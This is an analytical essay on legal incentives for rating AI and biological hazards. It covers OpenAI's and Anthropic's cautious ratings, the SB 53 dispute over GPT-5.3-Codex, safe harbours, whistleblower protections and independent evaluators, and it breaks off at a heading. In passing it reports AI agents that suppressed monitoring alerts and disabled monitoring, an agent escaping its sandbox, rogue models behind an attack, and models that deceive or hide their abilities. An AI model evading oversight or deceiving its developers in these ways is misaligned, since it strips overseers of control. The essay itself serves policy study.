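Anthropic set a precedent for cautious rating in May 2025, when it rated Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3 as a precaution. Opus 4 was the first of its models for which tests could not rule out the risks that level covers. Anthropic called the rating provisional and said it might relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

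OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored conversations about biology more closely.

The third model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity, a rating it had given no earlier model, because it was the first to reach the company's minimum scores on all three of its hacking tests, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in February. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited real flaws in web applications 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. In simulated computer networks,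 it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, while its predecessor completed 8.

OpenAI considers those scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because no one defends the simulated networks. In a separate test by Irregular, an outside security company, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI chose the High rating because it could not rule out that the rating was warranted.

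OpenAI had time to prepare. In the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it had rated the model below High but predicted that other models would soon reach that level. By February it had spent months building a system to detect suspected attackers, and it asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Such preparation lowers C, because a company with safeguards ready loses less time to a cautious rating.

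### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, said the company had left out safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's framework ties a High cybersecurity rating to these safeguards as well as to safeguards against misuse. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

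Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified the wording in the system card, where it wrote that high cyber risk triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It believed the model lacked that autonomy.

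The timing of that explanation weakens OpenAI's case. The company interpreted an unclear rule in the same document that relied on the interpretation, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But a simulated network is a limited test of autonomy, and a model can improve on its predecessor without reaching the level that triggers the safeguards.

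No penalty or court ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under other laws, and Xinhua's report of the suit mentions neither SB 53 nor this model.

The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved later models, so it does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it does suggest that the disputed safeguards address a real danger. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable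 monitoring.

### Did the cautious label create the legal risk?

If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex just below High, its framework would not have called for the disputed safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had no broken promise to complain about. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that OpenAI got into trouble for being careful, and advise the company to rate its own models lower.

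That conclusion is only partly right. The complaint depended on the label, but also on a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks and on safeguards that OpenAI had allegedly left out. The company could have kept the rating and avoided the complaint by applying the safeguards. It could also have changed the framework first, since SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Johnston made a similar point when he said the law only requires companies to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

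A lower rating would also have carried legal risk. OpenAI would have had to explain why a model that passed all three of its tests did not deserve the higher rating, and SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception already protects an honest company whose cautious rating turns out to be wrong, but not a company that rates its model cautiously and then fails to do what its framework requires.

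The expected fines are also small. If a cautious rating adds a 10 percent chance of paying SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million once, it adds $100,000 to C, or 0.5 percent of the invented company's $20 million. Legal fees and bad publicity would add more, but most of C comes from delay and safeguards, which immunity from fines doesn't reduce.

### A discount for owning up

The law can do more for a developer that rated its work too low and wants to correct the rating. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard law professors, worked out the economics of self-reporting in 1994. Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine and a 10 percent chance of detection, so a violator expects to pay $1 million. If the regulator reduces the fine to $990,000 for anyone who confesses, confessing costs slightly less on average than staying silent. Someone deciding whether to break the rule still expects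 to pay almost $1 million, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

The regulator saves on investigations when violators confess. Suppose 100 violations each leave a visible trace, such as a chemical spill. The regulator spends $200,000 investigating each one, identifies a tenth of the culprits, and fines them $10 million each, so it spends $20 million and collects $100 million. If all 100 violators confess and pay $990,000 each, it collects $99 million without having to search for anyone. The violators may prefer this too, because they exchange a small chance of a ruinous fine for a payment they can plan for. However, the regulator must still be able to catch violators who keep quiet, because otherwise they would have no financial reason to confess.

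Under-classification rarely leaves such a trace, so the saving would be smaller. If an agency audits a tenth of 1,000 ratings and 60 developers correct their own, the number of audits falls only from 100 to 94, a tenth of the remaining 940. The larger benefit is that 60 hazardous projects get the right safeguards.

Complete forgiveness would be a mistake, because the invented company could rate its model low, release it two months early, confess without penalty and keep the extra $15 million in profit. The regulator should therefore take back at least what the developer gained. But this company expects to pay only $5 million if it stays silent, so it will not confess if confessing costs $15 million. If the regulator charges it just under $5 million, it will confess and keep more than $10 million of the profit. A discount for confessing works well only when enforcement is strong enough that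 the expected sanction exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

### What polluters did when the EPA offered forgiveness

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such a discount since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that discovers its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation promptly, now within 21 days, and fixes it. It must report the violation before an inspector or an outside complaint would have exposed it. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and companies that keep repeating the same offence.

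Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied who uses the policy and what happens afterwards. In 2008 they combined records of disclosures, inspections and other enforcement. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, and also if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed.

In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short compared facilities that had voluntarily disclosed violations with similar ones that had not. Those that disclosed went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. This suggests that a voluntary report can be a useful sign of good intentions. It doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement, since a plant with a conscientious new manager might have both reported more and polluted less.

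Short and Toffel's 2010 study found less encouraging results for companies with bad records. The study tracked American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep the promise, while those with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor and often involved reporting or record-keeping. A safe harbour for hazard ratings could have the same weakness. Laboratories might readily correct the paperwork for a BSL-2 project while saying nothing about an experiment that could lose them a $3 million grant.

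### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot files a report within 10 days of an unintentional violation, the FAA generally does not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations,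 and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports. Large numbers of people will evidently describe their mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented, because better aircraft and training also made flying safer.

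The aviation system is a better model for reporting incidents than for rating hazards. AI researchers could learn from an anonymous account of how an agent escaped its sandbox, and companies might share more of these accounts if the body receiving them had no power to issue fines. But a regulator can't check the safeguards on a virus without knowing which laboratory has it, and likewise a developer that wants protection for a hazard rating has to give its name.

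### Biologists who over-report

The US policy of July 2026 has no safe harbour for investigators who rate their work too high. It sets penalties for false negative attestations, but not for honestly marking an ordinary experiment as potential DGOF. Over-reporting is therefore legally safe, but the investigator still has to complete extra paperwork and go through independent review.

Agencies could shorten that delay by having a small panel decide within two weeks whether a proposal belongs in the category. An investigator whose caution proved unnecessary would then lose about two weeks instead of several months. The panel would also cost less than paying the laboratory's salaries through a long review.

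Investigators who discover unexpected DGOF research need a different kind of protection, because reporting it can reveal that they failed to recognise the danger sooner. An agency could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence of that failure unless the investigator had ignored an obvious warning.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered giving AI companies much broader protection. SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private organisations assess AI models, and its first version offered immunity as a reward. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which a company sued over an injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that one of these organisations had certified its model at the time. The defence failed only if the misconduct was intentional.

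McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the bill's immunity with a weaker protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. By January 2026 the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill when it included immunity, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

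The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created two levels of voluntary standards, one for complying with state law and the other for going well beyond it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), failing to meet them would not by itself have made a company liable. Governor Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it.

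The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, keeps the rule that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can cite its audit, but the court can still find the company careless. This probably changes little, given the Consumer Attorneys of California's 2025 argument that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards.

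Even the original shield was not designed to encourage cautious ratings, because it rewarded a company for having a certificate regardless of how hazardous the company had rated its model. A company with a lenient certifier could have received immunity for a model whose hazard it had understated.

### A workable safe harbour

A better design would protect cautious ratings and late corrections on separate terms. The deadlines below are illustrative.

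| | Cautious rating of uncertain work | Correction of a rating that was too low |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Nobody may treat the rating as an admission that the work is hazardous | The regulator waives the punitive part of the fine but takes back the developer's gain |
| Time limit | Six months, with one extension if the developer supplies new test results | The developer reports within 15 days of learning of the problem |
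| What forfeits it | Leaving out essential safeguards or hiding test results | A deliberate lie, serious harm, repeated violations, or reporting only after an investigation has begun |

The higher rating and its safeguards would stay in place throughout the six months. At the end, the developer would have to either produce enough evidence for the lower rating or accept the higher one as final. This would prevent a company from claiming special treatment indefinitely by keeping a model in an uncertain class.

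The safe harbour also needs a rule for unclear frameworks. A company that thinks a safeguard does not apply should send the regulator its interpretation before release. If the regulator doesn't object within, say, 30 days, the company should be safe from fines until the regulator tells it otherwise. OpenAI could have used this procedure to get an answer about the phrase "in conjunction with" before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and California would have had a chance to disagree.

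Most of C would remain even with these promises. A regulator could lower it substantially by letting the company sell a provisionally rated model to vetted customers while it finishes the safeguards needed to sell to everyone else. If this recovered $10 million of the hypothetical company's lost profit, C would fall to $10 million. That is still twice the expected sanction of $5 million, so deterring a company willing to lie would also require a greater chance of punishment.

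### Whether protection shelters negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the victim's family could not have recovered damages from either the car company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee added that companies would have had a reason not to examine certified products for dangers, because knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional.

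It also predicted that competition among certifiers would lower their standards, since developers would prefer the least demanding one. These are strong reasons not to take away an injured person's right to sue. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a safe harbour that limits only the regulator's punitive fines and requires the developer to keep testing. Under that safe harbour, a negligent company would still have to pay its victims.

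The case is harder when the cautious rating itself would help a victim in court. A plaintiff might want to argue that OpenAI's High rating proves the company knew its model could hack. Under the proposed rule, the plaintiff could not use the rating this way but could still use the test results behind it, which are better evidence. The company would then have less reason to choose a reassuring rating.

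### When every model is High

Cautious ratings can become routine. OpenAI has treated one model after another as High for biology since ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.3-Codex received that rating even though it did worse than the median expert on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures. The rating was defensible because the model did better than the median expert on a test of practical virology. But if a company gives every new model the same rating, outsiders can't tell which ones worry it most.

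Companies are less likely to overuse a High rating if it still requires real safeguards, such as monitoring users and turning some of them away. Overuse would be more likely if a safe harbour removed every disadvantage of the rating, so the law should reduce those disadvantages without trying to eliminate them. Companies could also publish whether a High rating is confirmed or precautionary, and what evidence would change it.

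A Critical rating, the highest on OpenAI's scale, can seriously disrupt the company's work, because OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached that level, and OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company said an unreleased model called Astra presented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and that it had put its largest training runs on hold while it tested new procedures. It was also preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company considering a Critical rating has little reason to worry about a $1 million fine, and a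 safe harbour would not make up for the lost weeks of training.

### Labels without safeguards

A cautious rating protects the public only if the developer acts on it. The Midas Project's complaint was essentially that OpenAI wanted credit for the rating without doing everything it required. Companies can also weaken the requirements attached to a rating. In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a change that narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

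The law should therefore protect a rating only to the extent that the developer has applied the safeguards. OpenAI monitored GPT-5.3-Codex for misuse, so it could reasonably claim protection for its misuse safeguards. It could not claim protection for omitting the misalignment safeguards unless the regulator had first approved its interpretation.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, however, a company with nine of ten safeguards ready on release day would lose its protection entirely, and might then prefer the lower rating, which requires none of them. The regulator should instead specify which safeguards the company needs before release and set dates for the rest. For a model that might help hackers, monitoring for attacks should be ready before release, while a longer study of how the model behaves inside the company could wait until the company wants to use it there on a large scale.

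## The case for protecting and paying insiders who report

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has put its promised safeguards in place or whether the tests behind a rating were any good, but the people who ran the tests can. A researcher knows which results the company left out of its report, and a technician knows whether an altered virus spread between cages before the investigator signed a negative attestation.

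Supporters of whistleblower protection argue that insiders are therefore the cheapest way to raise p, the chance that someone detects and punishes an under-classification. Employees already have the evidence that an inspector would have to find, and mainly need to be able to report it without risking their livelihoods. If California Attorney General Bonta is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents, some of its staff must have known about the rest.

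Suppose 10 people at the invented AI company know that its model deserves the higher rating, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. If half of such reports end in punishment, p is about 5 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 40 percent and p to 20 percent, the point at which the company stops gaining from the lie. This assumes that the 10 people decide independently, but real colleagues may each wait for someone else to go first, and a company with something to hide can limit how many people know about it.

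### Silence at AI companies

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

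Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that year about agreements that allegedly broke the law by restricting what staff could tell the government, according to his office. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The case shows how hard retaliation is to prove, as Sayidali and colleagues argue, but it is not evidence that OpenAI retaliated.

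The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know that the agreements are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, treats the agreement itself as a violation, whether or not it silenced anyone. One such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

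### The laws and bills

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But an engineer in San Francisco could use that channel and still have little protection, because the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries.

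The proposed federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has versions in the U.S. House of Representatives and the U.S. Senate. The Senate version has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Both versions went to committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Brown's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* describes a separate proposal, in a House draft of the defence bill, for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department, with protected disclosures.

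Another version of the whistleblower protections appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. In July its sponsors turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The narrower bill no longer seems to include the protections, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists none. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after the bill's referral to committees. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

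| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants |
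| What they may report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around leading models | A breach of federal law, and disclosures that the law protects when federal employees make them | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
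| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers who can act | The company or an authority, and in limited cases the public |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | The old job, double back pay and damages | The old job, double back pay and damages | Compensation under national law |
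| Status | In force | Not passed | Not passed | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary did not issue a decision within 180 days. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration.

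### Why the wording matters

No federal law specifies how an AI company must rate its models, so an employee who reports a false rating is usually not reporting a federal crime or a breach of a federal rule. A statute that protects only reports of illegal acts would usually not protect that employee. The "substantial and specific danger" test is meant to fill this gap. It comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it.

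The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete those words. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The Great American AI Act draft leaves the danger test out of its own definition but refers to the federal employees' law that contains it, so a judge would have to decide whether a clause written for civil servants protects an engineer at a private company.

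How well each law works depends on how the developer under-classified. If a trial shows that a model can help novices grow a dangerous virus, and the company hides the result, a tester can point to a specific danger and a failure to respond. The federal bill would probably protect that tester. SB 53 should as well, because it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The danger test works much less well when a company avoids looking for danger. If a tester sees colleagues give a model poor instructions and too little time, neither the tester nor anyone else knows whether the model is dangerous. The tester can report only that the tests don't support the rating. SB 53 would cover that report if the company's published framework had promised better testing. The AI Act would cover it more directly because it requires companies to evaluate the most capable models with state-of-the-art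 methods, so a weak test is itself a breach. Congress could fill the gap by also protecting anyone who reports that a developer's tests were materially different from what it told the public or the government.

Whistleblower protections, however they are worded, do little for an employee who objects to a company's favourable reading of an ambiguous framework, unless the employee can show that the company did not believe that reading.

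Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety warnings only when the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic. They do not mention that it also protects reports that a company has broken the act, which is more useful to someone reporting a false rating. A worse defect of SB 53 is that it covers so few people. A programmer who happens to find altered test scores may not be covered, because the mandate is limited to people responsible for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects the programmer for reporting a breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger that is legal.

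Federal legislation could also weaken California's protection. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name SB 53 as a target. Employees might then have fewer violations of state law to report. But the bill would replace the state rules with federal ones, and California's general whistleblower law would still protect employees who report violations of the federal rules.

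Biologists who work on federal grants are better protected than AI researchers when they report hazards. The 2026 policy contains no whistleblower clause, but a separate law protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A postdoctoral researcher can therefore warn NIH about a risky experiment without having to show that it is illegal. The law's wording may also cover employees of AI companies with federal contracts, though Congress did not write it with them in mind.

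### The people the bills leave out

Outside evaluators often test a model under an unpaid agreement between their own organisation and the AI company. They may see the company report only its best results, but the federal bill would restrain only employers who pay the person reporting. It would stop an evaluation organisation from dismissing its researcher, but the AI company could still cut off the organisation's access to its models, which could end the organisation's work. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access under a written agreement.

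They also want protection for foreign employees, whose right to live in the United States often depends on their employer's sponsorship. Back pay awarded two years after a firing is of little use to someone who has already had to leave the country.

Another problem is that the federal bill doubles back pay without saying whether equity counts. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

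A hypothetical engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in shares that a dismissal would wipe out. The engineer expects a 40 percent chance of being dismissed for reporting, followed by a year without work and a 60 percent chance of winning in court. The expected loss is 40 percent of $2.3 million, or $920,000. Whether the engineer can afford to report could depend on one sentence in the statute about compensation for lost shares. If the court doubles the lost salary but awards nothing for the shares, the expected award is $144,000 (0.4 × 0.6 × $600,000), so reporting costs the engineer $776,000 on average. If the court doubles the shares as well, the expected award is about $1.1 million, and the engineer comes out roughly $184,000 ahead.

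### Suing for a share

At best, protection returns insiders to where they were before they reported, and most legal cases leave them worse off. A reward can make up for the years of stress and the damaged career. The oldest American reward scheme is in the False Claims Act, which lets an insider sue on the government's behalf.

An insider who sues under the False Claims Act files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If it does and the case succeeds, the insider usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. An insider who carries on alone and wins receives 25 to 30 percent. The Act also forbids retaliation.

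The biology policy seems to invite such suits, because award recipients will have to confirm that compliance is material to payment. If a technician proved that an investigator had signed a negative attestation knowing it was false, in order to win a $3 million grant, the technician would receive between $1.35 million and $2.7 million of the $9 million in triple damages, which is many years' pay for most laboratory staff.

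A case at Duke University shows that courts and universities take such claims seriously. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst, sued in 2013, alleging that a colleague had fabricated data on the lungs of mice and that Duke had used the data to win and keep federal grants. Duke settled in 2019 for $112.5 million, and Thomas received $33.75 million of it. But fabricated measurements are easier to prove than a dishonest forecast of what an experiment might produce. An insider suing over an attestation would also have to prove that the investigator acted knowingly and that the breach was material.

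Insiders also cannot bring these suits against many public universities. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that insiders cannot use the Act to sue a state, and courts usually treat state universities as part of the state. A technician at Texas A&M would probably have no case against the university, while one at Duke, which is private, could receive a large award.

Letting insiders sue on the government's behalf could also be unconstitutional. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed an insider's suit over medical billing in the *Zafirov* case. She reasoned that the insider was exercising the power of a federal officer without having been appointed as one. Four appeals courts had rejected similar challenges. The appeals court in Atlanta heard the *Zafirov* appeal in December 2025. If Mizelle's view prevails nationally, the Justice Department could still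 bring these cases on an insider's tip, but insiders could no longer pursue them when it declined.

Employees of AI companies have less to gain from the Act, because a company that sells a model to the public with a false rating may not have taken any federal money. They could go to the SEC if the company also misled investors. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. California could create its own reward, but 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine is only $300,000, one year's salary for the hypothetical engineer.

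### Evidence from corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' share was 41 percent in health care, where insiders can often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays so many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. The gap suggests that money encourages employees to report, though health care differs in many other ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody discovered.

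In a later, more careful comparison of companies, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the rewards that the SEC began to offer after 2010. Some companies already faced a similar risk from insiders under state laws, so the new rewards should have changed their behaviour less. Among the newly exposed companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others. Jetson Leder-Luis studied False Claims Act suits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion, mostly because other providers stopped billing in the same way.

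These are good reasons to expect rewards to deter false hazard ratings, though probably less than they deter billing fraud. This is because a fraudulent bill leaves a record that a court can compare with the treatment the patient received, while a hazard rating is often a judgement about something that has not happened.

In survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that those who felt a strong moral duty to report needed no payment, and that a small payment could discourage them from reporting. Many AI safety researchers and biosafety officers chose their work because they worry about the danger, so protection and a channel that gets results may matter more to them than payment.

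Retaliation is common, though estimates vary with whom researchers ask. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 percent of the named employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In a 2010 survey by the board that hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those colleagues had identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The employees in the first study had publicly exposed major frauds, so their experience is probably the better guide for someone who accuses an AI company of hiding a dangerous capability.

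There are only a few public cases in biology. Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at the drug company Pfizer, complained about safety in her laboratory and believed that an engineered virus there had made her ill. A federal jury in Connecticut awarded her $1.37 million in 2010 for retaliation. At Texas A&M, university staff knew about the unreported brucellosis infection, but an outsider exposed it. Laboratories that hold select agents must now give their workers the number of a federal hotline that takes anonymous safety reports. Workers may be using the hotline without the public knowing, so the small number of public cases does not prove that insiders stay silent.

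### Dangerous details in a report

Companies and security officials worry that a whistleblower could release the information that makes a model or pathogen dangerous. An employee who wants to prove that a model can help build a weapon might copy the instructions it produced, and a technician might send a reporter the genetic sequence of an altered virus.

The American proposals limit this risk by protecting only lawful disclosures to officials and managers. But those officials include every member of Congress, and few congressional offices can store a weapon recipe safely. Gitau and colleagues would also protect an employee who went public after official channels had failed, or because the danger was serious and imminent. Their protection would not cover classified information, but a privately developed recipe for a pathogen may not be classified.

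An insider can usually write a useful report without disclosing dangerous information. For example, an employee could report that a model scored 80 percent on a virology test in March but that the company published a score of 55 percent. An investigator with the right clearance could then demand the records. A law that protected public statements about ratings, scores and missing safeguards, but not the release of recipes, sequences or model weights, would allow most of the important warnings.

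The boundary will still cause disputes. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for what it called leaking. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had resented his memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

### Honest disagreement

Scientists often disagree about hazards, and some will report a colleague whose classification is reasonable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ratings are too low and the rest are correct. If insiders report 40 percent of the low ratings and 4 percent of the correct ones, the regulator receives 20 sound complaints and 38 mistaken ones, so about two-thirds of the accused developers would have done nothing wrong.

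A mistaken complaint does limited harm if the regulator can check it quickly against the test records. The bills therefore protect anyone with a reasonable belief. Protecting only employees who turn out to be right would be much worse, because nobody can be sure in advance. Rewards need a stricter standard, like that of the False Claims Act, under which an insider receives nothing for exposing an honest error. Lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds also have little reason to take a weak case.

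Protection can also be abused. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could file a complaint to look like a victim of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a report, which would make this tactic more attractive. An employer could rebut the presumption with records showing that it had planned the dismissal before the report, but a small laboratory with poor personnel records would find that difficult.

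### Teams too small for anonymity

Anonymous channels protect insiders only when many people could have made the report. If three people ran the test, their manager has at least a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported it, and better odds if only one of them had argued about the result. In biology, the suspect may be a doctoral student whose career depends on the supervisor's recommendation. The supervisor could retaliate by writing a slightly weaker letter, for which no court can award damages.

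The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel proposed a partial answer in 2019. If a regulator investigates only after complaints, every investigation reveals that someone complained, so the regulator should sometimes investigate without a complaint. If insiders report 5 of 100 laboratories, and the regulator inspects those 5 along with 15 others chosen at random, the head of an inspected laboratory can infer only a 25 percent chance that someone there reported it. The inspectors would have to interview every team member in private and avoid questions that only one person's report could have prompted. The 15 extra inspections use up some of the money that the regulator saves by relying on insiders, but they will also catch some false ratings that nobody dared to report.

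## The case for evaluators the developer does not choose or pay

Insiders can report only what somebody in the organisation has noticed, so if a company never tested its model properly, its staff have no alarming result to disclose. An outside evaluator can run the missing test. But developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to agree with the developer's rating.

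Supporters of independent evaluation want a regulator to assign the evaluator, pay it and check its work. The developer then can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator loses no business by reporting bad news.

The invented AI company faced only a 5 percent chance of punishment, partly because outsiders examined just one rating in five. If the law required an evaluation of every model, and the evaluator exposed half of all false ratings, the chance of punishment would rise to 25 percent, above the 20 percent at which the company stops gaining from the lie. But if the company hired an evaluator who exposed only a tenth of false ratings, the chance would still be 5 percent, even with an outside evaluation of every model.

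### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

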